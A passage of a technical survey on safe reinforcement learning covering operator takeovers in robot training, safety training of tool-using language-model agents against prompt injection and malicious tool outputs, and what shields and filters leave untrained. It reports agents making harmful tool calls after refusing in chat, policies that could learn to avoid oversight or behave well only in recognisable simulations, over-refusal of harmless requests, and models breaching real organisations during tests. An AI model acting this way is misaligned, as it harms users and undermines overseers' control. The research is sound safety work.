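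The theorem applies only to a policy that is optimal for the intervention reward, and it limits how much return the policy loses but not how many accidents it has. It also assumes that the penalty falls on the action the operator objects to, while the algorithm penalizes the step before the takeover. These are the same step only if the operator reacts exactly one step late.

### Good judgement matters more than good control

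Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with simulated experts of varying skill who intervened either by the assumed rule or at random. The tasks were turning a pen with a robotic hand and making two simulated robots walk or hop. The table gives the success rate for the pen task and, for the other tasks, a score where 100 is the level of a reference expert.

| Task and expert's own score | RLIF, assumed rule | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
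|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker, about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper, about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper, about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF did far better than its weakest experts when takeovers were well timed. However, its training data started with 10 to 50 recorded runs from expert datasets, so it could also learn competent behaviour from those.

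The results depended heavily on good judgement about when to take over. When the researchers gave the weakest Walker expert a value function trained on data from a 10 per cent expert, the score fell from 103 to 34. Random takeovers worked well only on the walking and hopping tasks, and best with strong experts, probably because the experts' own steps filled the data with good examples.

A human operator then trained a real robot arm, starting from five imperfect demonstrations. In 20 minutes, including resets, the arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth and succeeded in 95 per cent of trials. The description of these trials mentions no operator, but Luo and colleagues report task success without saying whether there were collisions or damage, so the experiment doesn't measure safety.

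### Why people take over

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) compared the assumed rule with the behaviour of eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 transitions. The researchers trained a strong policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge the robot's actions.

They found that the robot's actions were about equally good, relative to the best action, whether or not the person took over. What differed was the recent past. People tended to intervene after the value of the robot's state had stopped rising or had begun to fall over several steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a model in which takeovers become likely when

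V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ

where V is the value of a state and k is the number of steps the person looks back. They used the model to rank six learning algorithms in simulation, and the ranking matched the one from real users exactly. A ranking based on RLIF's rule agreed less well. The researchers had tuned k and δ on human data, however, and eight people at a screen may behave differently from someone standing beside a heavy machine.

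If a takeover follows a stall, penalizing the last step may punish a harmless action. The corrections were imperfect too, which undermines the +1 label in PVP. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that poor human actions damage learning. The problem grows with the robot's complexity, and *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers on humanoid robots as data of mixed quality from the start.

Teegavarapu and colleagues do the opposite of RLIF and give takeovers a bonus. They train two critics to prevent the misbehaviour that Peng and colleagues saw with their +1 reward. The first critic learns only the task reward. The second adds the bonus to the operator's actions but takes the value of the next state from the first. The bonus therefore raises the value of the operator's actions but not of the steps that led to the takeover. Their method, Q-OIL, achieved success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than competing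 methods in simulation and on real robots. Unlike RLIF and PVP, it needs a task reward.

### Late takeovers and unprevented crashes

Operators can also take over too late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path. If the operator intervenes just before the robot hits a tree, the correction shows how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the path. In the paper's experiments, the human sometimes failed to react in time or waited to see whether the agent would recover, and some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash.

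RLIF can handle some delay. If a decision makes a takeover unavoidable 20 steps later, Q-learning carries the penalty back to that decision, where it is still worth −0.82 at a discount factor of 0.99. This requires enough data to tell which decision was responsible. Zhu and colleagues instead ask the operator roughly how late each takeover was. Their software then learns how much to penalize each action by comparing stretches of driving that ended in a takeover with stretches that didn't. In simulated driving and with a simulated humanoid, this led to fewer crashes than methods that ignored the delay.

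Such corrections don't help when the accident happens before anyone intervenes. Suppose the operator takes over if the robot approaches the cliff slowly, but reacts too late to stop it from falling if it approaches fast. Under RLIF's rule, the slow approach earns a return of −1. If the fall ends the episode and the designer adds no penalty for it, the fast approach earns 0, the highest possible return, so the robot would learn to approach fast and fall.

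None of the papers reports this behaviour in its experiments, and RLIF's simulated experts intervened almost immediately. In the pen task, takeovers became rarer as the success rate rose, which suggests the robot was avoiding them by doing the task well. PVP's policies and the mobile robots also performed well without an operator. But PVP's crash rate in MetaDrive shows why designers should count accidents separately from successes.

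### Leaving the decision to a learned agent

Software can intervene more consistently than a person. *UniIntervene++* describes three recent systems that automate takeovers on real robots. AutoSERL guides the robot with a single demonstration and helps it recover from failures that the designers defined in advance. UniIntervene takes over when the estimated value of the robot's state keeps falling, much like the people in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues. Its intervention module learns before the robot starts training and then stays fixed.

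UniIntervene++ keeps learning alongside the robot. A scheduler, trained with a form of deep Q-learning, chooses among the robot's policy, a controller that steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, and a program that carries out the task using estimated object positions. The scheduler receives the task reward minus a penalty for calling the controller or the program. The robot's policy does not receive this penalty.

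The policy could come to depend on constant help, as some of the docking agents did. The system therefore makes the policy act alone at regular intervals, and for longer periods when it does well.

The researchers tested the system on five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, with 60 test episodes per task. Training took between 29 and 131 minutes.

| System | Average success | Training steps under human control |
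|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL (human operator) | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Some form of help, mostly automatic, still controlled the robot for 56 per cent of the training steps. In the ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent during training, and its success rate without help reached 88 per cent.

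The remaining human takeovers happened mostly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. They are probably the clearest evidence of danger in the data, but the system stores them as demonstrations of what to do and records no penalty for the action that made the operator step in.

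## Language-model agents whose harmful tool calls are simulated

A language-model agent is a text-generating model connected to programs for email, files or payments. Unlike a robot, it has to write each action down before anything happens. To send an email, it writes a *tool call*, a short structured text that names the tool and gives its arguments, such as the recipient and the message. Another program reads this text and carries out the call. During training, that program can pass the call to a simulator instead, so no email is sent.

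| Part | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| State | The conversation so far, including earlier tool results |
| Proposed action | The text of the tool call |
| Safeguard | The program that keeps the call away from the real tool |
| Next state | The conversation with a simulated result added |
| Penalty | A low score from fixed rules or from a second model that acts as a judge |

The record contains a simulated next state and an assigned penalty, as it did for the rover that Phan and colleagues retrained. But here the whole run continues inside the simulation, so on-policy algorithms such as PPO can learn from the later steps too. The judge can also penalise an attempt that would have failed, such as a call to delete a file that doesn't exist.

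According to *CM2* (2026), the dominant approach to reinforcement learning with tools is to simulate the tools with language models, because real tools take so much engineering to maintain. Training on tool calls matters because a model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still carry it out with a tool. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on matched requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10 to 52 per cent of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to unsafe tool calls.

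### How a low score reaches the tool call

Several of the experiments below use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), an on-policy method. The model attempts the same task several times, and the software scores each attempt. The software then subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation and uses the result to make the text of that attempt more or less likely.

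Suppose a model responds to the same malicious request eight times. It refuses six times, scoring 1 each time, and makes the harmful call twice, scoring 0 each time. The average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each refusal +0.58 and each harmful call −1.73, so a score of 0 works as a penalty. Replacing the 0 with −100 would not change these values, because the division cancels the size of the gap between the two scores. The size matters only when there are more than two possible scores.

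If all eight attempts contain the harmful call, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from them. Unlike Q-learning with a terminal penalty, GRPO can discourage a harmful call only if the model sometimes does something better.

### Training with fixed rules

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. When a model wrote a tool call, the software paused the model, ran the call in a sandbox and returned the result. A language model had generated 20,000 user requests and 5,000 tool outputs for the project, some of them malicious.

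The model earned a reward for calling a tool when the request was harmless and for refusing without making a call when it was malicious. If the request was sensitive, such as deleting files, the model had to ask for confirmation and follow the answer, which the sandbox picked at random. All other behaviour earned zero. The researchers first checked only for tool calls in the expected format, but the model still tried to call tools in other ways, so they added a classifier to check whether it had refused.

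The table shows the models before and after training on both malicious users and malicious tools.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own malicious requests (higher is safer) | 0.9 | 99.9 | 5.6 | 99.2 |
| Own malicious tools (higher is safer) | 0 | 92.5 | 0 | 94.6 |
| Agent-SafetyBench (higher is safer) | 15.3 | 50.1 | 31.9 | 43.5 |
| InjecAgent (lower is safer) | 36.8 | 28.3 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
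| Own usefulness test (higher is better) | 56.0 | 92.5 | 75.0 | 94.6 |
| BFCL-Live (higher is better) | 75.2 | 54.7 | 74.8 | 42.2 |

The models did almost perfectly on malicious requests from the same kind of generator as the training data. They improved much less on the public benchmarks, and their score on BFCL-Live, a public test of ordinary tool use, fell by more than a quarter. Training against one threat also didn't protect against the other. When the 14B model trained only on threats from users, its score on InjecAgent, where the attack comes from a tool's output, worsened from 12.4 to 51.4.

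### Scoring each part of a run

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single rule with a checklist for each task, covering the choice of tools, their arguments, the final answer and helpfulness. Programs checked every item except refusals, which a second model identified. The 805 tools were imitations written in Python. Of the 2,353 training tasks, 2,000 were harmful. The researchers used GRPO with eight attempts per task.

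| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, failures | 61.1 → 16.3 | 59.3 → 21.0 | 54.7 → 40.4 |
| InjecAgent, successful attacks | 5.5 → 0.1 | 2.9 → 0 | 0.4 → 0 |
| AgentHarm, harm score | 52.9 → 0 | 57.8 → 0 | 23.6 → 2.5 |
| Agent Security Bench, successful attacks | 91.3 → 47.3 | 99.0 → 78.0 | 69.5 → 69.8 |
| BFCL, correct tool use | 83.7 → 79.5 | 85.3 → 82.5 | 68.4 → 71.0 |

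Training made the models only slightly less useful. The training environments used tool names from Agent-SafetyBench and InjecAgent, but the code was new and none of the test tasks were included. The other two safety tests, AgentHarm and Agent Security Bench, are therefore better evidence of how the models behave with unfamiliar tools. In AgentHarm, the models almost stopped carrying out openly malicious requests. But in Agent Security Bench, where an attacker inserts instructions into the user's prompt, 47 to 78 per cent of attacks still succeeded after training.

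Loye and colleagues also tested how much each part of the checklist contributed on Qwen3-8B. Removing the score for choosing tools lowered the model's safety score by 5.7 points, while removing the score for the final answer lowered it by 12. Much of the improvement therefore came from judging what the model told the user, and less from penalising its choice of tools.

For comparison, they trained the same models with rules adapted from Sha and colleagues. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the average of the four risk scores from 52.7 to 24.2, while the checklist reduced it to 15.9. On GLM-4.7-Flash, training with the rules left the model unable to use tools, and its BFCL score fell to zero. Its average risk score was still 24.6, lower than the 28.2 of the working model trained with the checklist, since an agent that does nothing can appear safe.

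### Comparing whole runs

A single score per run can hide when the agent went wrong. One agent may refuse a planted instruction immediately, while another opens a sensitive page before refusing. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) had a judge model compare four attempts at each task in pairs and pick the safer and more appropriate attempt in each pair. The number of comparisons an attempt won determined most of its reward. They also gave the agent a refusal tool that ended the run.

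The models were trained on Agent-SafetyBench and tested on other benchmarks. The table gives results from Agent Security Bench, where direct attacks are in the user's prompt and indirect attacks are in a tool's output.

| Model | Successful direct attacks | Successful indirect attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% → 42% | 40% → 33% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 46% → 29% | 46% → 43% | 44% → 85% |
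| Phi-4 | 19% → 28% | 28% → 39% | 78% → 91% |

Phi-4 became more useful but less safe. Before training, it had refused many harmless requests, which the reward also corrected. When Agarwal and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B's runs individually instead of comparing them, direct attacks succeeded 51 per cent of the time, so most of that model's gain depended on the comparisons.

### Attacks that change during training

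*ToolHazard* (2026) handles planted instructions with a reward equal to the score for the user's task minus the score for the attacker's. If each score is 0 or 1, an agent that completes both tasks earns zero, the same as an agent that does nothing.

In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker as well as the agent. A learned world model predicted the web page after each click, and the attacker, also a model, could insert one misleading notice per run. The agent, a Qwen3.5-4B model, received +1 if it succeeded, 0 if it failed but avoided the specific action the attacker wanted, and −1 if it failed and took that action.

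After training, the agent completed 57 per cent of tasks against the attackers used in the project's training, up from 48 per cent, and 31 per cent against Kimi-K3, a stronger model that took no part in training, up from 23 per cent. These figures count completed tasks, so they don't show how often the agent obeyed an attacker. The agent completed 81 per cent of tasks when nobody attacked it, so one notice from Kimi-K3 still lowered its completion rate by 50 percentage points.

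### When the run-time check is gone

Other systems check the agent's tool calls during use without changing its weights. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a separate model to judge each tool call before execution, and *ToolSafe* (2026) also gives the agent feedback from its guard. Both papers report results for the agent and guard together, as with the Atari agents that kept their Blocker.

*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same check for both purposes. Its agent repairs an overloaded power grid. The software tries each proposed call on a copy of the grid simulator and rejects the call if it overloads a new line or makes an existing overload noticeably worse. A check of the total overload would be easier to pass. For example, it would accept a call that changed the overloads on two lines from 10 units each to 19 and 0.1, because the total would fall from 20 to 19.1 even though the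 overload on one line nearly doubled.

The researchers then trained the agent with GRPO, using a reward based on this line-by-line check. With the check removed, the trained agent scored 0.844, compared with 0.778 for the untrained model. When trained with any other reward they tested, the agent did no better than the untrained model once the check was removed. This is the most direct evidence here of what an agent retains from training without the safeguard, but the gain is small and comes from a simulated grid.

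### Whether later training erases the lesson

The Atari agents forgot their penalties as they continued to learn. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested whether language models also forget their safety training as they continue to learn. One model simulated the tools, and two others scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Most of the 144 tasks were legitimate requests with hidden risks, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files.

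He collected 3,888 runs and used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of recorded runs to favour the better one. The model makes no new attempts during training. He trained four models first for safety and then for helpfulness, and tested them on tasks held out from both stages. They kept 84 per cent of the safety gain, measured against models trained only for helpfulness. For example, if safety training alone led to a score of 2.5 and helpfulness training alone to 1.0, keeping 84 per cent would mean a final score of 2.26.

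The second stage also discouraged large departures from the safety-trained model, which may explain part of this result. Ordinary training for new tasks may not do this. Across all the training configurations, safer models were less helpful, even when Plaut rewarded both safety and helpfulness at once. Some runs in his data scored well on both, such as those in which the agent gathered information and then offered the user a choice.

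### Recognising a simulation

If simulated tools differ visibly from real ones, a model can learn to behave well only in the simulation, like the policy that the evolutionary algorithm found in Langlois and Everitt's experiment. Loye and colleagues told the model that wrote their scenarios to use natural names and avoid placeholders such as "TestCorp123", which may help prevent this.

These training experiments provide little evidence on whether agents recognise simulated tools, because none compares how often a model makes harmful calls with simulated and with live tools. Loye and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs testing with live tools. Hashmi and colleagues ran some of their agents in a real browser, but without attacks. After the first stage of training, which included no attacks, the agent completed 79 per cent of tasks in the world model, according to a judge, and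 44 per cent in the browser, under a strict check of the submitted form. The browser rejected malformed actions that the world model had accepted. The gap shows that the simulation was inaccurate. It does not show that the agent recognised the simulation, although a model could use such differences to do so.

### When the test environment is not sealed

All of this training depends on simulated calls having no real effect. This has to hold many times, because the model can learn from harmful calls only by making them. Loye and colleagues' settings imply 48,000 attempts at harmful tasks for each model.

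The assumption that a sandbox is isolated from real systems can fail. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported that month in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. These were tests rather than training runs, but training in a sandbox depends on the same isolation. If a call reaches a real system, the software may still record it as simulated and add a penalty, while the damage goes unnoticed.

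The risk depends on how the simulator works. A language model that only writes a mail server's simulated reply can't send the email, but a sandbox that executes code needs reliable barriers around its files and network connections. Even a text-only simulation can disclose information if the judge runs on another company's computers. Hashmi and colleagues sent their generated tasks and runs to other companies' services, and warn that anyone using private data would need additional safeguards.

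## What is known about states the training never reached

Most of the tests described so far put a trained policy in the same kinds of situations as its training. In real use, a policy will sooner or later end up somewhere else, and its training data may contain nothing about what to do there. This can happen in four ways:

| Gap | What is missing | Example at the cliff |
|---|---|---|
| Untried action | A record of one action in a state the agent has visited | The robot has often stood at the edge but never proposed the shortcut |
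| Unvisited state | Any record of the state | No training run took the robot to the far side of the path |
| Guarded region | Records from beyond the boundary that the safeguard enforced | The shield always stopped the robot 2 m from the drop |
| Forgotten penalty | A lasting effect of a penalty the agent once received | The network learned to avoid the shortcut, and later training overwrote this |

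The guarded region also consists of unvisited states, but more training adds no data about them as long as the safeguard keeps the agent out. Forgetting, which made the Atari agents relapse, is the only case in which the data once contained what the agent needed to learn.

### A second edge

Suppose the robot's path runs along a ridge with a drop on each side. At the edge from the worked example, the shortcut is a step left, over the drop, and the detour is a step right, onto the path. A gust of wind, which never occurred during training, can push the robot to the other edge, where a step right is fatal and a step left leads back to the path.

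With a terminal penalty of −5, a table of values then looks like this:

| | Step left | Step right |
|---|---|---|
| First edge | −5 | 8.1 |
| Second edge | 0 (initial value) | 0 (initial value) |

At the second edge the robot picks at random, so half of all gusts end in a fall. A penalty of −5,000 at the first edge would make no difference.

A neural network uses the same weights to compute its estimates for both edges, so its estimates at the second edge depend on what it learned in similar states. If the two edges look alike to the robot's sensors, the network will probably rate a step to the left as bad and a step to the right as good. Because the second drop is on the right, the robot then walks over it almost every time, which is worse than picking at random. If the drop had been on the left again, the same estimates would have kept the robot from falling. Nothing in the training data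 shows which case applies.

### Two policies that fit the same data

Two policies can choose the same action in every recorded state and still differ at the second edge. If a gust blows the agent there, policy A steps left and survives, while policy B steps right and does not. Every transition in the data, real or virtual, starts in some other state, so both policies fit the data equally well, and another million training runs without wind would not distinguish them.

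No learning algorithm solves this, whatever the size of the penalty. Suppose two mountains differ only at the second edge, where the drop is on the right on one and on the left on the other. Without wind, training produces the same data on both, so the algorithm produces the same policy. Whichever step that policy takes at the second edge is fatal on one of the mountains. If the policy picks at random, its risk of falling is at least one half on one of them.

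Penalty data alone can't prove that a policy is safe, because a proof also needs an assumption about the states missing from the data. One such assumption is the model a shield relies on. Plaut and colleagues instead assumed that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The deployment bound for SAILR avoids such an assumption by limiting how often the policy takes a blocked action and counting every run in which it does so as a failure.

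### What 1,000 clean runs show

Engineers can also test the policy and count failures. If it fails with probability p on each run, the chance of no failures in 1,000 independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.003. A policy with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in such a test more than 95 per cent of the time. Engineers who see no failures in 1,000 runs can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.3 per cent.

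When no run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. This approximation works well from about 30 runs. Twenty clean trials, as in several of the robot experiments, only give a limit of 14 per cent. The *Neural Simplex Architecture* policies that proposed no unrecoverable action in 1,000 runs could still propose one in up to 3 of every 1,000 runs. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version of this calculation, the *Clopper-Pearson interval*, to estimate how often an action leads to each possible next state. For 0 in 1,000, the upper end of the interval is 0.37 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

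The limit applies only to a frozen policy whose runs start and unfold like those in the test. Suppose a gust hits the robot in one run out of 10,000. There is then a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 test runs contain no gust, so policy B would probably pass. The limit would still be correct, because policy B fails in only 0.01 per cent of runs on this mountain. But on a windier mountain, where a gust hits one run in five, policy B fails in 20 per cent of runs, which the test on the calm mountain does not reveal.

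### Where the safeguard keeps the data empty

A working safeguard leaves the least training data on the states where recovery matters most. Suppose a shield stops a robot 2 m from a drop, although the robot could still turn round at 0.5 m. Closer than 0.5 m, no action helps, so missing data there does no harm. Between 0.5 m and 2 m, the right action would save the robot, but the robot never entered that zone in training and so never practised that action there.

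While the shield is on, a mistake at the 2 m line is harmless because the shield returns the robot to states it saw in training. Without the shield, the same mistake takes the robot into the empty strip, where it has to choose its next action without having trained there.

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated teams of robots to reach their goals without colliding. During training, a filter corrected the teams' unsafe commands. When the filter was turned off, robots trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) collided in 98 per cent of episodes. One reason is action aliasing, in which SAC can overvalue unsafe commands because the filter corrected them before they could cause collisions. The other is that the filter had kept near-collisions out of the training data.

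Learned safeguards can also fail in situations their training data didn't cover. *FAITH* (2026) trains a safety filter partly on runs by a backup controller. When the researchers replaced these with runs by the filtered task policy, safety fell. They suggest that the filter may then have had to judge situations unlike those in its data.

### Asking the filter about invented states

Nobody has to visit a dangerous state to find out what the filter would do there. Gadipudi and colleagues use this to fill the guarded region:

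1. The software invents states in which robots are close to an obstacle, a wall or each other and moving towards it. It also uses recorded states and slightly altered copies of them.
2. In each state, a simple controller proposes a command that leads towards the goal, and the filter corrects it.
3. The policy learns to imitate the corrected command. It also trains on the actions that the robots really executed.

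These records contain no penalty. The filter outputs an action to take, whereas a penalty only marks one action as bad, and the policy still has to find a better one.

The table shows the share of episodes that had a collision after the researchers removed the filter. They compared their method with CBF-RL, a 2025 method by Yang and colleagues that also trains with a filter but adds a safety term to the reward. All robots in the table could sense only their surroundings.

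| Robots and obstacles | Command sets | Imitating the filter | CBF-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | speed | 0% | 0% |
| 1 and 4 | acceleration | 0% | 2.7% |
| 3 and 2 | speed | 0% | 5.7% |
| 3 and 2 | acceleration | 0% | 22.7% |
| 3 and 4 | speed | 0% | 4.7% |
| 3 and 4 | acceleration | 0% | 44.0% |

Each figure comes from 300 episodes, so a zero means a collision rate of at most about 1 per cent. Yang and colleagues developed CBF-RL for single robots, which may explain some of its collisions in teams. With the new method, three robots among four obstacles still collided in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes when the policy received the whole scene as input instead of the local surroundings.

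Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee for robots whose commands set their speed. The filter limits a robot's approach speed to α times its distance from a safety margin of width ρ around the obstacle. If the policy runs without the filter and never exceeds that limit by αρ or more, the robot never hits the obstacle. With α = 2 per second and ρ = 0.1 m, the excess must stay below 0.2 m/s. Small excesses don't add up over time, because the permitted speed falls as the robot gets closer.

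In practice, the excess speed is small only on average over the invented states. The proof then gives a limit for each obstacle and each step:

collision probability ≤ C × average squared excess speed / (αρ)²

C measures how well the invented states cover the real ones. If C is 10, the robots enter any region at most ten times as often as the software sampled it. With an average squared excess of 0.0001, the limit is 10 × 0.0001/0.04 = 2.5 per cent. This is loose for a single step, and summing it over a 100-step run gives no useful limit. If wind pushes the real robots aside but the software never invents states where this has happened, no finite C exists and the guarantee no longer holds.

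### Agents that lost their shield

An experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict all this. According to the abstract, agents that first learn with a shield remain safe afterwards, so a designer can eventually switch off a shield that is too cautious.

The experiment used six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of the situation. In one, it crosses a maze of traps without knowing its exact position. In another, it must reach a door before a faster robot catches it. The shield masked forbidden actions. The main results are for REINFORCE, a simple on-policy algorithm.

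After 1,000 episodes, the researchers either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 towards 0. The agents kept learning. The table gives the average number of violations per task. Each column apparently covers 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
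| Never a shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was suddenly switched off, the trained agents still broke the safety rule in about one episode in ten. That is half the rate of agents that never had a shield, but it is hard to call safe. The claim in the abstract fits gradual removal much better, with one violation in 1,000 episodes. Carr and colleagues write that gradual removal doesn't prevent violations completely, and that an agent relies too much on the shield when it is removed suddenly.

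The agent received no penalties for blocked actions, because the mask prevented it from taking them. Once the shield allowed forbidden actions, the agent received the environment's own rewards for real accidents, such as −1,000 for stepping on a trap. In the refuelling task, a collision simply ended the episode. The gradual method therefore filled gaps in the data with real experience, but the agent committed 27 violations per task.

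Agents that lost their shield suddenly had 69 times as many violations to learn from as agents that lost it gradually, yet they ended up with 100 times as many afterwards, so the number of accidents can't explain why gradual removal worked better. Perhaps the gradual method let the agent correct one mistake at a time while the rest of its behaviour stayed intact, but the experiment didn't test this. It also tested the agents on the tasks they had continued to practise, so it provides no evidence about unvisited states.

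The earlier paper *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) also reported encouraging results. Agents trained with a mask still produced useful behaviour after the researchers removed it. But useful behaviour in a game can include many invalid actions, because most of them have no effect, whereas a single unsafe action could send a robot over a cliff.

### Penalising every forbidden action

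A designer can close the first gap without any accidents if the shield can list all forbidden actions in a state. Whenever the agent visits that state, the software adds a virtual transition for each forbidden action, whether or not the agent proposed it. If the robot stores its values in a table, it then learns to avoid the shortcut at the first edge even if it never tries it.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) show in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* that when training a neural network makes an action less likely in visited states, the action also becomes less likely in unvisited ones. This can suppress valid actions, which they define as actions that are both possible and safe. In their example, an agent walks along a corridor to a staircase. "Descend" is useless in the corridor, so every update there makes it less likely. By the time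 the agent reaches the staircase, the only place it needs to descend, it hardly ever tries to.

For a policy that chooses among n actions, they prove that the probability of the suppressed action in the unvisited state is at most

e^(−K) / n

K is the total suppression from all updates so far. With ten actions and K = 5, the probability that the agent takes the suppressed action is at most 0.07 per cent, or about once in 1,500 visits on average. The proof assumes that the visited and unvisited states have similar features inside the network. In the networks measured, the correlation between these features was 0.4 to 0.8.

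On the ridge, this effect could make the robot fall. Penalties for stepping left at the first edge also make the robot less likely to step left at the second edge, where that is the only safe action. More penalties at the first edge would make this worse. The same effect would help if the drop were on the left at both edges.

Zabounidis and colleagues recommend masking forbidden actions and training part of the network to predict which actions are valid. In their tests, replacing the mask with these predictions after training lowered the score only from 43.9 to 43.2, while ordinary masked agents did badly without the mask. The predictor has learned to distinguish a staircase from a corridor, so it should generalise better than a penalty, but its prediction at a second edge unlike anything in its training data would still be a guess.

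### Lower values for actions outside the data

*Conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't need a list of forbidden actions. It lowers the estimated value of actions that the data don't contain. For each recorded state s and executed action a, it adds this term to the error that the network minimises:

λ [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The sum runs over all available actions a′, and λ sets the strength of the effect. The first part of the term is close to the highest value of any action in s. Minimising the whole term therefore lowers high values and raises the value of the recorded action.

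This fixes the problem with the executed-action record at the first edge, where the shortcut kept its initial value of 10. With the new term, every record of the detour also lowers the shortcut's value. That value soon falls below the detour's, and the robot stops proposing the shortcut, even though it never received a penalty. Harmless untried actions, such as waiting, lose value in the same way.

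The state s in the formula always comes from the data, so the term is never applied at the second edge. In a table of values, both steps at that edge keep their initial value of 0. In a network, their values may change, but only as a side effect of training on other states.

*Implicit Q-learning*, a 2022 method by Kostrikov and colleagues, avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. It estimates how good a state is from the better actions recorded there and trains the policy to imitate those actions. Gadipudi and colleagues used it in place of SAC because it never has to evaluate an unsafe proposal that the filter corrected. They added the invented states because, they note, the method gives the policy no guidance in states missing from the data.

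### Checking the network instead of testing it

Formal verification can cover states that no test has visited. It uses software to try to prove that the network chooses a safe action in every state within a given range.

For a very simple network, we can do this check by hand. Let x be the robot's distance to the right of the ridge's centre line, and let the second edge cover all positions from 0.6 to 1 m. Suppose that in this range, the network's score for a step to the left exceeds its score for a step to the right by 2x − 1. This difference is smallest at 0.6 m, where it is 0.2, so the robot steps left everywhere at the second edge, even though it has never been there. A real network may have very many such linear pieces, and the software has to check every piece that overlaps the range.

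The proof requires someone to specify that a step to the left is the safe action there, which is the same information a shield needs. To prove that a whole run is safe, the designer also needs a model of how the robot and the wind behave. Carr and colleagues mention verification as one reason to remove a shield, because the analysis then only has to cover the policy.

For small environments, software can calculate the failure probability of a complete policy. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) used the program PRISM to do this for five tasks with 202 to 2,000 states. They trained some agents without a shield but with penalties for real violations. In a task where the agent chose between a safe road and a dangerous one with higher rewards, the finished policy was unsafe in 40 per cent of episodes.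 In another, where the agent earned rewards close to a gravity well, it was unsafe in 99 per cent. The penalties were strong, but the more frequent rewards outweighed them.

PRISM needs the true probability of every transition. Brorholt and colleagues could supply these because their environments were simulations. If the wind speed were incorrect, the calculation would be exact only for a mountain with that incorrect wind speed, not for the one the agent was on.

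### Keeping a shield that was learned from data

The remaining option is to leave the safeguard on, as Oh and colleagues recommend. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the training filter and trains the policy to choose strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. The policy then never has to act without the filter in the guarded region, and forgetting a penalty is not dangerous as long as the filter works.

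One simple safeguard is to keep a list of past mistakes. The shield in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) stores every combination of state and action that led to a catastrophe and blocks it from then on. A fleet of cars could share the list, so that no car repeats another's mistake. But the shield blocks only exact matches, which hardly ever occur when states are continuous. According to the paper, a network trained on the list could recognise similar mistakes, but it might also block safe actions or fail to block a mistake on the list.

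Shields with guarantees for all states used to require a complete model. Two methods from 2026 instead estimate the transition probabilities from data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a simulator to try every action in every state that matters for safety, between 10 and 20,000 times each. They calculate an interval for each transition probability and build a shield that assumes the worst values within those intervals. With 95 per cent confidence, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the probability of a violation below a limit the designer chooses.

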